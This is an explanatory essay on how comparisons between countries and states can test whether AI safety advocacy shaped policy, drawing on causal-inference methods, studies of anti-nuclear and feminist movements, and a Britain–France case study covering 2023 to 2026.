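# Comparing countries and states to judge how much AI safety advocates influence policy

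## What a comparison between places can show about influence

Since about 2023, a number of governments have signed declarations on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), opened offices that test these models and, in a few cases, passed laws that put duties on developers. Over the same years, research institutes, charities, funders and campaign groups have pressed governments to guard against severe risks from advanced AI. Some countries and American states have many of these advocates and others have few, and their policies also differ. Comparing places is one way to find out whether the advocates account for any of the differences in policy.

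In 2023 Britain founded a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models or researches their risks. Britain also has organizations that work on those risks, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. How much they influenced this decision depends on what Britain would have done without them. If it would have founded the institute anyway, they made little difference, however busy they were, but if it would not have, they were decisive. There are many possibilities in between, such as Britain founding something later, smaller or with a different task.

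### The counterfactual and its stand-in

Judging how much AI safety advocacy organizations influenced policy in Britain in 2023 requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened with the same ministers, AI companies and newspapers but without those organizations. The statistician Paul Holland describes the difficulty in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Every unit under study, whether a schoolchild, a plot of land or a country, has two potential outcomes: Y(with), the outcome with the cause present, and Y(without), the outcome with it absent. The effect of the cause on that unit is Y(with) − Y(without). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

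He allows that causal knowledge is possible, because an investigator can fill in the missing outcome with an assumption. The dispute is then about how believable the assumption is. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on assumes that it would otherwise have stayed off, as it was a second earlier. Applying the same reasoning to Britain means assuming that, without the advocates, the country in 2023 would have been like it was in 2018, when it had fewer of them. That is hard to believe, because the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave every government a new reason to think about AI.

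A researcher can instead estimate the missing outcome from another place. If France resembles Britain in everything that matters for AI policy except the advocates, then what France did shows what Britain would have done without them. Holland calls this assumption unit homogeneity. Laboratory scientists make it plausible by preparing specimens until they look identical in every relevant respect, though even then they cannot prove it. Researchers cannot prepare countries this way. They also cannot randomly assign advocates across a large number of countries and compare average outcomes, as medical trials do with treatments, because funders and campaigners choose where to work and few governments have any frontier AI policy.

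Holland also points out that an effect is always relative to some alternative, which arguments about influence often overlook. "Britain without its AI safety organizations" could mean a Britain in which the same people had never taken an interest in AI, or one in which they had become civil servants or professors and advised ministers in those roles. The organizations would look much less important against the second alternative, even though their actual work is the same in both comparisons.

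### Similar places and different places

There are two classic ways to choose the places. The method of difference compares two places that are alike in every respect but one and have different outcomes. That one difference must then be the cause, or an indispensable part of it. Political scientists today call this kind of comparison a most-similar-systems design, which *Small n-Methods*, a textbook guide from Oxford University Press, describes as comparing very similar systems to explain the differences between them. Britain and France are a natural pair because both are European states with nuclear weapons, strong universities, and about the same population and wealth.

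The method of agreement, now called most-different-systems design, compares places that share an outcome but have little else in common, and looks for the one other circumstance they share. Britain, the United States and Singapore, for example, all announced safety institutes in late 2023. They differ in size, constitution and party system, so anything else all three had is a possible cause. That might include advocates, a large technology sector, English as a language of government, or an invitation to the same summit.

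The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave both methods their usual form in *A System of Logic* (1843), but he thought neither could work on nations. For example, proving that a protective tariff makes a country rich would require two nations identical in people, resources, habits and laws, except that only one had the tariff. Mill argued that no such pair can exist, because nations alike in everything else would have adopted the same tariff. Differences in law are "effects of pre-existing causes", and whatever led one nation to protect its industry may also have affected its wealth in other ways.

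The objection applies almost unchanged to AI policy. Advocates gather where there are universities, donors, AI laboratories and officials willing to meet them, and each of these can shape policy without any advocate's help. But Mill was asking for proof, and much evidence that falls short of proof is still useful. How much his argument weakens a particular comparison depends on why the advocates are where they are. If they settled in a city because a particular philosopher taught there, the comparison is nearly fair, since their reason has little to do with how the government would later treat AI. The comparison is not fair if they came because the leading laboratory was there, since the laboratory could have shaped policy itself.

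Mill had a separate objection to the method of agreement. He acknowledged that when he first laid out his methods, he assumed for simplicity that every effect has only one cause. But the same political outcome can have many causes. One government may found a safety institute because advocates persuaded it, another because it wants to host a summit, and a third because it hopes to attract companies. The method looks for a circumstance common to all three, so it would rule out the advocates even though they were decisive in the first case.

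If a country founded an institute without any advocates involved, advocates may still have had influence in Britain, though people often infer that they had none. Holland does use the method of agreement to rule out causes, but in his version the same unit has the outcome both with and without the cause. A comparison of different countries supports only Mill's more cautious conclusion that the outcome sometimes occurs without the cause, which leaves open whether the cause contributed where it was present.

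### Measuring organized AI safety presence

The comparison is between places with more and less organized AI safety presence, meaning the organizations, funded staff, government advisers and campaigners in a place who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. The term excludes engineers who make products more reliable and groups concerned only with other issues, such as copyright. No single number measures this presence fully, and the available measures have different flaws.

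Counting organizations is the easiest way to compare places, but the count can be misleading. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a contractor's personal notes from several weeks of mapping the field for the research program MATS, reports many websites with a statement of the problem, a contact address and no sign of later activity. Each of these adds as much to a simple count as Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group with 34 employees and a budget that the notes put at probably more than $20 million a year. The count also misses organizations whose names do not mention AI safety. Institut Montaigne, a general French think tank, called in April 2023 for France to lead research on the safety of general-purpose models and for rules on dangerous ones, as its *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* sets out. A list of dedicated AI safety groups would omit it and so understate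 the advocacy in France.

Counting staff solves the problem of empty websites but creates others. Some people hold several posts. The contractor found one man in a senior position at four organizations, because he had funded many of them and often took a leading or advisory role. Staff lists also omit contractors, and some organizations work on AI only part of the time. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, devotes an estimated 10 to 25% of its money and effort to AI risk, so it is unclear whether to count it as a fifth of an organization or leave it out. The hardest case is China's AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that has no staff of its own and almost no budget, yet can credibly claim government support. Its headcount is zero, but its members may well have better access to officials than a fully staffed charity has elsewhere.

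Grant totals by location have the advantage of being in dollars, but they can misstate where the money is used because the address on a grant is often an intermediary's. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for example, handles research expenses for 26 groups and helps another funder administer grants, and part of its work concerns risks other than AI. An organization may also receive money in one capital and spend it in another. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, describes a new London office and plans for a larger presence in Washington in 2026. A map of headquarters would count GovAI in only one country, although it belongs in the counts for both Britain and the United States.

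Placements in government come closest to what most people mean by influence. GovAI reports that alumni of its programs went to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) in 2025. But nobody can take a job at an institute before it exists, so using that job as evidence that advocates' presence in Britain led to the institute's creation would be circular. Only placements made before a decision can help explain it. A simple count of placements also gives a former fellow who drafts answers to constituents' letters the same weight as one who briefs the minister.

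Public directories such as *In-person AI safety communities* list many local groups and meetups, along with how active they are and whether AI safety is their main concern. The Dutch Network for AI Safety, for example, hosts meetups and helps people find places to learn. Such groups show interest among students and professionals, but they may have no contact with a government.

Country figures are easier to find for research than for advocacy. The table of institutions in *AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), lists 646 articles on AI safety from Carnegie Mellon, 588 from Tsinghua University, 494 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 340 from the Technical University of Munich. Of the nine institutions with the most articles, six are American, two Chinese and one German. None is British, although Britain was among the first countries to found a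 safety institute. This suggests that publishing on AI safety is different from getting a government to act on it, and that the number of articles is a poor guide to whether a government will act. It does not refute the idea that advocates matter.

France should not be treated as a country without AI safety advocates, either. *Announcing CeSIA* introduces a Paris-based AI safety center that works on governance and education and runs accredited courses at the École normale supérieure. Nearly every real comparison is between places with more advocacy and places with less, so it estimates the effect of that difference, which will be smaller than the effect of having advocates at all.

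### Statements, institutions and laws

A comparison needs to define the outcome as carefully as the cause. The term "AI safety policy" can mean at least three things, and a government can produce any one of them without the others.

A government statement, such as a speech, a summit declaration or a signature on an international agreement, takes little effort to make, and a successor can drop it. An institution is a larger commitment because it has staff, a budget and a task. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a survey by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, left Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea out of its analysis because they had not announced substantial detail on their plans, although all five had joined the international network of safety institutes. A comparison based only on signatures would have put these five level with Britain.

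Comparisons also depend on dating each decision correctly. CFG traces the British institute back to a taskforce of April 2023. Someone who dates the decision to that autumn, when the institute got its name, may credit meetings and grants that came after the government had acted.

Binding law is the most demanding outcome, since it imposes duties on companies that have the means to resist. The relevant kind is a frontier AI law, which here means a binding statute that places safety duties on the developers of frontier AI. For 2025, the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) lists a British plan to criminalize AI tools that generate sexual images of children. Such a law would count in a tally of "AI laws", but it should not count in a test of whether advocates concerned with severe risks got their way, because it would place no general safety duty on the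 developers of frontier models.

Influence over one kind of outcome is weak evidence of influence over another. Advocates with good contacts in a ministry may be able to get an institute funded, which few people oppose, but fail to get a statute through a parliament that companies lobby. Two authors who agree on every fact could then argue for opposite conclusions about the advocates' power, one by citing the institute and the other by citing the missing statute.

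### A worked example

Suppose a researcher scores the AI safety policy of two places on a scale from 0 (no policy) to 10 (a strict, well-enforced frontier AI law). Only place A has advocates. Both places start at 2, and five years later A scores 7 and B scores 5.

A's rise of 5 points does not measure the effect of its advocates, because B rose by 3 points without any. If A would also have risen by 3 points without advocates, they account for the other 2. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison place from the change in the place being studied over the same period. Its requirements are weaker than Mill's. The two places may differ in lasting ways, such as wealth or legal tradition, as long as those differences would not have made their policies change at different rates. No later data can confirm the assumption that the two places would have changed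 in parallel without the advocates.

Two facts that the scores don't include could change the estimate. First, officials in B may have copied one point's worth of their policy from A, where advocates had brought it about. Without advocates anywhere, B would then have risen by only 2 points, and A would have done the same under the parallel assumption, so the effect would be 5 − 2 = 3. Second, A may have a large AI lab's headquarters, and the lab's importance to the local economy may explain two points of A's rise. That would leave 3 points to compare with B's 3, so the effect would be 0.

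| What happened | Rise in A | Rise in B | Estimated effect of advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the scores | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B copied one point from A's advocates' work | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A laboratory's headquarters explains two points in A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The same four scores are therefore consistent with any effect from 0 to 3. More precise scoring would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about what caused the two governments to act. The correction for copying applies only if advocates caused A to adopt the measure that B copied. If A would have adopted it anyway, B's full rise of 3 should still be subtracted.

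### How comparisons go wrong

The laboratory in the example is a confounder, a factor that affects both where advocates are and what policy is adopted, so that the two move together without one causing the other. According to Holland, when a cause has the same effect on every unit, the observed difference between units with and without it equals the true effect plus an error, which is the difference that would have existed anyway. In the laboratory example, the true effect is 0 and the error is 2, so the observed difference is 2.

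Industry location is the most obvious confounder for frontier AI, and it could make regulation either more or less likely. A government with a leading laboratory in its territory has more to regulate and more expertise to hire, but also more to lose if the company leaves. Measuring industry location also takes some judgment. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns each system to the country of the main organization behind it and includes every system trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, which costs roughly hundreds of thousands of dollars. That threshold is far below the frontier, so a country could have many systems on the chart but no developer that a frontier AI law would cover.

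In reverse causation, advocates settle in a place because its government is already receptive. An organization that wants to be useful to officials has good reason to open its office where they will listen. A researcher who finds many advocates and much policy in the same capital cannot tell from that alone whether the advocates influenced the policy or a receptive government attracted the advocates. Measuring the advocates' presence well before the policy was adopted helps but does not settle the matter, since a well-informed funder may predict that a government will be receptive.

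Spillover occurs when advocates' influence crosses a border and affects the comparison place too, as with the copied point in the example. France offers a real case of at least an attempt at such copying. A later Institut Montaigne paper, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, cited the institutes announced in Britain, the United States and Singapore at the end of 2023, said France was now behind, and called for an evaluation center as a first step in 2024. If British advocates helped bring about the British institute, and that institute then strengthened the case for a French one, the gap between the two countries understates what the British advocates achieved. The paper shows that Institut Montaigne used the foreign institutes as an argument, but not that the argument moved the French government. Institut Montaigne had also made similar recommendations in April 2023, before any of those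 institutes existed, so the foreign example added force to a case it was already making.

Spillover can also lead researchers to overcount independent cases. If five countries set up institutes and four of them modeled theirs on the first, only one decision was independent, so the five do not count as five confirmations of anything. Anthropologists encountered this problem when comparing customs across societies and call it Galton's problem. *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method* (Lijphart 1971) applies the term to the study of politics.

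A common shock, such as the release of ChatGPT, reaches all the compared places at about the same time. Difference-in-differences removes the shock's effect if it moved both places equally, but not if one place was more exposed for reasons unrelated to advocates. It also doesn't help when the researcher compares events that took place at different times, such as the international summits. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023 and France an "AI Action Summit" in early 2025. A difference between the two hosts could explain the change of title, but *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, an opinion article by Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, lists other possible explanations: changes of government, more urgent competing priorities, and a stronger sense of competition over AI. Several of these would also have applied to a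 London summit in 2025. Because the place and date both changed, a researcher cannot separate their effects using the titles alone.

Whittlestone also recommends that advocates draft regulation in quiet years, so that it is ready when an AI incident or a startling new capability brings politicians back to the subject. If influence works like that, the drafts go unused until such a shock occurs, and a government without drafts then has nothing to pass. A comparison between places with and without advocates would show a large effect just after a shock and none in a calm year, and both results could be correct for their dates.

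Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing cases by their outcome. Suppose sixteen of twenty states have AI safety groups. Four of those sixteen pass a law, and so does one of the four states without groups. A researcher who studies only the five states that passed a law finds advocates in four of them, or 80%, and may conclude that the advocates had influence. But 80% of all the states had advocates, and one in four states passed a law with or without them. The states where advocates worked hard but no law passed would have revealed this, but they get the least attention because few people want to write about a bill that died in committee.

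The last difficulty is that comparisons between countries involve, in Lijphart's words, "many variables, small number of cases". Britain and France differ in their advocates, their laboratories, their electoral systems, their relations with Washington and their membership of the European Union. With only two countries and one difference in outcome, any of these, or any combination of them, could explain it. A third country may rule out a few explanations, if we assume that the same causes operate everywhere. Lijphart calls comparison a very imperfect substitute for experiment, but suggests using a close study of a few cases to form hypotheses and then testing them statistically on as many cases as possible. The fifty American states are the obvious cases to use for such a test.

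### How far a comparison should move belief

An imperfect comparison is still evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the observed difference would be if advocates had influence, compared with how likely it would be if they had none. Suppose a place with advocates adopts stronger policy than a place without them. An illustrative judgment might put the probability of this result at 0.8 if the advocates had influence, because influence does not always produce a visible difference, and at 0.5 if they had none, because a laboratory, a party or an ambitious minister could easily have produced the same gap.

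The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Someone who began with a 50% belief in influence, or odds of 1 to 1, multiplies those odds by 1.6 and ends at 1.6 to 1, or about 62%. A skeptic who began at 20% ends at about 29% and still has reason to think influence is unlikely.

With the same figures, failing to find the difference would change belief more than finding it did. The probability that the place with advocates did no better is 0.2 if advocates have influence and 0.5 if they don't. The ratio is 0.4, which lowers a 50% probability of influence to about 29%. A researcher who looks only at pairs where the advocates' side came out ahead will therefore miss the more informative results, which are evidence against influence.

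The 0.5 is the estimate that most needs improving. A researcher can lower it by finding evidence against the rival explanations, such as a comparison place with a laboratory of the same size, or a record that officials opposed the policy until a particular group brought them a draft. If such evidence lowered the estimate to 0.2, the same observed difference would raise a probability of 50% to 80%. Such evidence usually comes from dated drafts and minutes within one place, and it can be more informative than comparing another pair of countries.

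Each additional pair of places strengthens the evidence only a little. Two independent comparisons, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, would raise a 50% probability to about 72%, and it would take five to pass 90%. Independent comparisons are also hard to find. Pairing Britain with France, then Germany, then Italy uses the same British decision three times, and if something peculiar to Britain in 2023 explains that decision, it explains all three results.

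## How the method fared on nuclear power and violence against women

Political scientists compared countries to explain the results of campaigns long before anyone campaigned about AI. In the 1980s, Herbert Kitschelt closely studied anti-nuclear movements in four countries. Mala Htun and Laurel Weldon later scored seventy countries on their policies against rape, domestic violence and other violence against women. Both studies reached clear conclusions about why some governments acted and others did not, but neither ruled out every rival explanation.

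### Four anti-nuclear movements

In the 1970s France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany were building nuclear power stations, and protest movements in all four tried to stop them. France pressed ahead, while the other three retreated from their original plans. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Kitschelt argued that the movements shared the same aim, drew on the same kinds of activists and at first faced much the same alliance of industry and officials. He therefore looked for the explanation in the countries' political systems, which differed, and classified each system in two ways.

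A political system is open if outsiders can get their demands heard. This is more likely when several parties compete for votes, the legislature can make policy independently of the executive, and officials are used to dealing with many interest groups. A system is strong if the government can carry out its decisions, which is easier when power is centralized, the state controls much of the economy, and courts seldom intervene. Kitschelt compared four countries, one for each combination of open or closed and strong or weak.

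| Country | Access for outside demands | Capacity to carry out policy | Average delay of nuclear plants by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | 26 months |
| United States | Open | Weak | 86 months |
| France | Closed | Strong | 16 months |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | 56 months |

The delays are for plants that were due for completion between 1976 and 1980.

Kitschelt uses openness to explain the movements' tactics. Swedish and American opponents mostly worked through parties, hearings, petitions and lobbying, because these gave them some chance of success. French and West German opponents relied more on mass demonstrations and on occupying building sites. Exceptions included the American protesters who occupied the site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Kitschelt adds that the student movements of the late 1960s had also been more militant in France and West Germany than in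 the other two countries, which suggests that the pattern had little to do with nuclear power. But he also notes that the anti-nuclear groups recruited some of those students, who may have brought their tactics with them.

Kitschelt needed both classifications to explain results, which he divided into procedural gains (such as a right to be heard), substantive gains (changes in policy) and structural effects (changes to the political system itself, such as the rise of a new party). Sweden was open enough to take up the movement's demands and strong enough to act on them. After a referendum in 1980, its parliament decided to finish the planned reactors and then phase out nuclear power. In the United States and West Germany, opponents could obstruct their countries' nuclear programs but nobody could replace them with a settled alternative, so the result was stalemate. The French government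 could ignore the protests and build reactors. Closed systems also pushed opponents to found their own parties, the most successful of which was the West German Greens.

The delays fit this account fairly well. They averaged 71 months in the two weak states and 21 in the two strong ones, a gap of 50 months, compared with only 20 between the open and closed systems. But delay is a poor measure of Sweden's policy because it leaves out the decision to phase out nuclear power altogether. Judged by construction schedules alone, the Swedish movement would appear to have achieved little more than the French one.

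If Kitschelt is right, a government's failure to act is weak evidence that the campaigners in that country were ineffective, since the same campaigners might have succeeded under another constitution. But his findings don't apply directly to AI. Opponents of nuclear power wanted to stop something, so a stalemate was a partial victory for them. Advocates of a frontier AI law want the state to do something new, so in a weak state a stalemate benefits the companies opposing the law.

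### What four countries cannot settle

Four countries can hardly test Kitschelt's theory, though they can illustrate it. A formula that explains the delays by a starting level, an effect of openness, an effect of strength and an extra effect of having both has four unknowns. Because the four countries supply only four results, the formula would fit perfectly whatever the delays had been. Kitschelt defends his theory by saying that he derived his expectations from a general argument about political systems. This limits what he could claim, but he already knew how the conflicts had gone when he wrote.

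Other factors that fit are also easy to find. There are only three ways to divide four countries into two pairs, so an irrelevant factor present in two of them has a one-in-three chance of separating the long delays from the short ones. Federalism separates them, since the United States and West Germany were federal and France and Sweden were not. Kitschelt would count federalism as one reason a state is weak, but it might instead have mattered because it gave local opponents a regional government to win over.

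Kitschelt examined one rival explanation in detail, another scholar's argument that countries without strong domestic energy companies protect nuclear power more firmly from its opponents. This fits France and the United States, but Kitschelt points out that West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries and still retreated from nuclear power. *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, makes a similar point about dependence on imported energy. West Germany imported 58% of its energy and France 75%, yet the nuclear debate went very differently in the two countries. The comparison weakens the idea that dependence alone decided the matter, but the figures differ enough that dependence may have contributed.

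Elizabeth Boyle's *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (1998) later explained anti-nuclear lawsuits in the same four countries with a different pair of factors: how centralized a country's politics is and how sharply it separates the state from society. Boyle found considerable litigation in the United States, West Germany and France. The French lawsuits fit poorly with Kitschelt's classification of France as closed, because going to court is a way of working within the system. Access to courts didn't guarantee success. Kitschelt reports that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a nuclear plant's license.

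A more basic limitation is that the design includes no country without a movement. Comparing the four countries can suggest why similar movements got different results, but it cannot show how much any of them achieved. American plants might have been years late even if nobody had protested, because growth in demand for electricity slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, giving utilities their own reason to postpone construction.

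Felix Kolb tried to improve the design by including more countries. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, he compared eighteen industrialized democracies in the years before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, using the gap between the nuclear capacity each had planned and the capacity it built. He complains that nearly all earlier studies covered four countries or fewer, usually the same four, and drew more conclusions than they had observations. He also says that Kitschelt and most others never tested whether the strength of the movement mattered. Kitschelt had reasons to think his four movements were similar in strength, but he acknowledged that reliable membership figures were hard to find, so the similarity was closer to an assumption than a finding.

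Kolb scored each movement's local resistance to nuclear sites and its mass protest, each from 0 to 4. He measured political openness with an index of six features, including federalism, referendums and the number of parties. He also considered public opinion and divisions among political and business leaders, and concluded that both mattered, along with political institutions and how achievable the movement's goal was. He did not list movement strength among the factors that mattered. This supports part of Kitschelt's account but suggests that Kitschelt overstated the role of institutions.

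Kolb points out that antinuclear movements had different goals. In Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, the movement arose before the country had a nuclear program, so it only had to prevent one from starting. Elsewhere, governments and companies had already spent heavily on reactors. A movement may therefore look powerful merely because its goal was easier to achieve.

He left eight countries out of his sample, including Australia, South Korea and New Zealand, because he couldn't find good studies of their movements in English. Scholars write more about large and successful movements than about small ones, so leaving these countries out may have brought back some of the selection bias he criticizes in others' work.

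Kitschelt treated the four political systems as constant over his period, and the French case gives him some support. The Socialist government that took office in 1981 allowed local referendums on nuclear projects, but regional authorities could overrule the results, so the change of party opened the system very little. However, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's reading list *Political Opportunities and Contexts*, a 1996 study by Dieter Rucht compared women's and environmental movements in France, West Germany and the United States and found that the structures around them changed over time. A political system treated as constant cannot explain why a campaign fails in one year and succeeds in another. But a scholar who counts every change that helps a movement as an "opportunity" will always find one after a success. *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (Meyer and Minkoff,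 2004) found in data on the American civil rights movement that results vary significantly with how broadly researchers define the term.

### Seventy governments and violence against women

Htun and Weldon (2012) compared far more countries in *The Civic Origins of Progressive Policy Change*, at ten-year intervals from 1975 to 2005. They scored each government from 0 to 10 on the range of its measures to combat violence against women, such as new laws, shelters, police training and public education. A government that addressed several kinds of violence in several ways scored higher than one with a single strict law. The score measures what governments adopted, not whether violence fell.

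They gave feminist movements separate scores for strength and autonomy. A strong movement could command public support and attention, whether or not it had changed any policy. An autonomous movement governed itself and was not part of a party, a trade union or the state. They argue that autonomy matters because the concerns of a women's section inside a party have to compete with the party's other priorities, and violence against women has seldom ranked high.

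With seventy countries, Htun and Weldon could use statistical controls, which test whether an association persists among countries that are alike in some other respect. Their controls included national wealth, the share of women in the legislature, the power of left-wing parties and the ratification of international agreements. Countries with strong, autonomous feminist movements still had broader policies. Their later summary, *Feminist Mobilisation and Progressive Policy Change*, calls feminist activism the most important and consistent factor, ahead of left-wing parties, women legislators and wealth.

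This ranking depends on which changes one compares. Going from a weak movement to a strong one is a much larger change than adding one percentage point of women in parliament. The ranking also does not show how many of the policies would have been missing without the movements.

Defining strength without reference to policy was the right decision, because otherwise the finding would be true by definition. But even a careful coder could still score successful movements too high. To judge how strong a movement was in 1975, a coder has to rely largely on later accounts by scholars and activists, who tend to describe movements that won as strong.

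Reverse causation is harder to exclude. A government that pays for shelters creates jobs for feminist organizers and gives their organizations a public role, so policy can strengthen a movement as well as result from it. Leaving out groups that belong to the state removes some of this effect, but not the part that comes from grants to independent groups. Having data from four dates helps, because researchers can check whether countries with strong movements in 1985 had expanded their policies by 1995. But ten years is a long gap, and public opinion might have strengthened the movement first and changed the policy later. Kolb criticizes studies of women's movements, including an earlier one by Weldon, for ignoring public opinion. The same objection applies to the study of seventy countries, but it would be hard to address because few of those countries have comparable surveys going back to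 1975.

Htun and Weldon had to account for international influence, which Kitschelt could largely set aside. During the period they studied, the United Nations and several regional organizations adopted agreements on women's rights, so a government might have acted because of one of these rather than because of feminists at home. They therefore included the agreements in their analysis and asked whether these had more effect where the domestic movement was strong. They concluded that strong movements use agreements to press governments to keep their commitments. This is plausible, since an agreement that nearly every country has ratified cannot by itself explain why only some of them acted on it.

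Htun and Weldon also argue that feminist movements helped to create the international norms. If so, controlling for the agreements removes part of what the movements achieved, and a country with few feminists that acted under international pressure looks like evidence against the movements' influence. The estimate of that influence would then be too low, and judging by how much requires a detailed history of who acted first. In 2015, Htun and Weldon corrected a passage that could give the impression that Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch had no women's rights projects before a United Nations conference in 1993. The passage was background and not part of the scoring, but it concerned the question of who acted first.

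### What a comparison on AI would need

Researchers comparing AI policy could fairly easily copy the separate scoring and improve on it. One team would score each place's organized AI safety presence at a fixed date, using budgets and staff lists from that time. Another team would score the policies without seeing the first team's results. A place with many advocates and no policy would then count as evidence against the advocates' influence, because nobody could decide afterwards that the advocates must have been weak.

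Several time points are harder to obtain for frontier AI, because governments have been making policy on it for about three years, whereas Htun and Weldon could observe thirty years of policy. Scoring governments every few months would help establish whether advocates arrived before or after a government became interested, but it would add little evidence on laws, because most governments would score zero every time.

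The most serious constraint is that few places have passed a frontier AI law so far, which makes comparisons on AI more like Kitschelt's study of four countries than Htun and Weldon's of seventy. Suppose that half of all places have many advocates and that this makes no difference to whether they pass such a law. The first three places to pass one would still all come from that half about one time in eight. With ten places, that would happen about one time in a thousand. Even ten would be weaker evidence than this suggests if some of them had copied their law from another.

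## Britain and France from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the British and French governments seemed to take opposite sides on frontier AI. On 1 and 2 November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and his government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent safety institute. A week later French officials in Brussels opposed binding rules in the European Union's AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Britain had more organizations working on severe AI risks than France, so by Mill's method of difference, the advocates would seem to explain the difference in policy.

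### An institute, a law and a change of title

France led the opposition to regulating foundation models and then gained support from Germany and Italy, according to a Euractiv report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarizes. At a technical committee of the member states on 9 November 2023, opponents spoke against any such regulation, and the European Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. On 18 November the three governments circulated a paper that proposed a code of conduct instead of binding rules. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, describes the French position as a sudden U-turn, but Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that the three governments had been moving away from the draft for some weeks before they circulated the paper.

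The three governments got only part of what they wanted, because the act that negotiators agreed on 8 December still puts duties on the developers of the most capable models. Three days later Emmanuel Macron, the French president, complained that Europe was legislating too early. Numerama's *Ce n’est pas une bonne idée* reports that he accepted regulation in principle but warned that if Europe regulated faster and harder than its competitors, it would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

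Britain was not proposing binding rules either. At Bletchley and at a later summit in Seoul, companies voluntarily committed to have their models tested, which is close to the code of conduct that France wanted. The two governments therefore held similar views on law in November 2023, but Britain had built an institution and held a summit about severe risks, while France had used its influence to weaken a statute. British advocates could at most take credit for the institution and the summit.

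Even the institutional difference narrowed when the French government announced INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025. INESIA is a federation of existing public bodies and has no regulatory powers, as TRT Global's *Emmanuel Macron veut une Europe leader de l’IA* explains. A researcher who recorded only whether and when each country set up a safety institute would find no difference except that France acted fifteen months after Britain.

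France held its own summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. In the Bloomberg column *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Olson complained that Macron had used the event to announce €109 billion of investment and to advertise French technology. About 60 countries signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which has six main priorities. One lists safety among several desirable qualities, including openness and inclusiveness. The others concern access to AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation.

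### Who had Sunak's ear

The argument that advocates brought about the British decisions rests mainly on whom the government appointed. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a hostile report by a campaign group, describes the Taskforce as full of conflicts of interest with technology companies and counts several adherents of effective altruism among its members. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited money and time, and its donors have paid for much of the research on severe AI risks. The Citizens' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an article for Byline Times, warns that the Taskforce might sideline public safety. The group's evidence is an analysis of members' backgrounds, which can establish that people with these ties served on the Taskforce but not which decisions they changed.

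Some of the Frontier AI Taskforce's appointments are easy to connect to AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who had begun to warn about advanced AI, joined its advisory board alongside figures from British national security, according to the Taskforce's first progress report. The Taskforce made Yarin Gal of Oxford its research director and took on David Krueger of Cambridge, who works on AI safety, as a consultant. But Computer Weekly reported that its director, Ollie Ilott, had run Prime Minister Sunak's domestic private office, which suggests that Sunak did not hand the subject over to outsiders.

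The government set up the body in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with stated aims that included building British capability in AI and encouraging its use. Gal and Krueger arrived later, so they cannot have caused its creation, but they may have changed its direction. In its September progress report, the taskforce announced its new name, "Frontier AI Taskforce", and gave the severity of frontier risks as the reason. It also argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Two months later, developing tests as a neutral third party became the purpose of a permanent institute. If advocates and sympathetic researchers made a difference in 2023, it was most likely through this change of purpose.

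Other accounts credit Sunak himself. In a *Time* article carried by Magzter, two people with knowledge of a Downing Street meeting recall that the heads of three AI companies expected to talk about economic opportunities. Sunak instead asked about risks and why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and he invited them to the summit. If this was the meeting that Downing Street recorded on 24 May, it was six days before the declaration was published. In that case, either Sunak had heard about the declaration in advance or the witnesses have merged two conversations. This uncertainty hardly affects what the account suggests about Sunak's motives, but it shows how hard it is to establish the order of events within a few weeks.

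The declaration also makes it harder to separate the laboratories' influence from the advocates'. The company chiefs signed it, but the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, wrote it and collected the signatures. Anyone who says that Sunak acted because the laboratory chiefs alarmed him is therefore partly crediting an American advocacy organization. French ministers could read the same declaration, so a comparison of Britain with France would miss any influence that reached both countries in this way.

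The heads of AI laboratories also had access to government. New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind in London, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. In November 2024 Hassabis addressed the cabinet of Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, at the meeting where ministers agreed on the government's commitment to AI. Sunak was worried about extinction and Starmer's cabinet was short of money, yet both turned to Hassabis, so his access alone does not determine what a government does.

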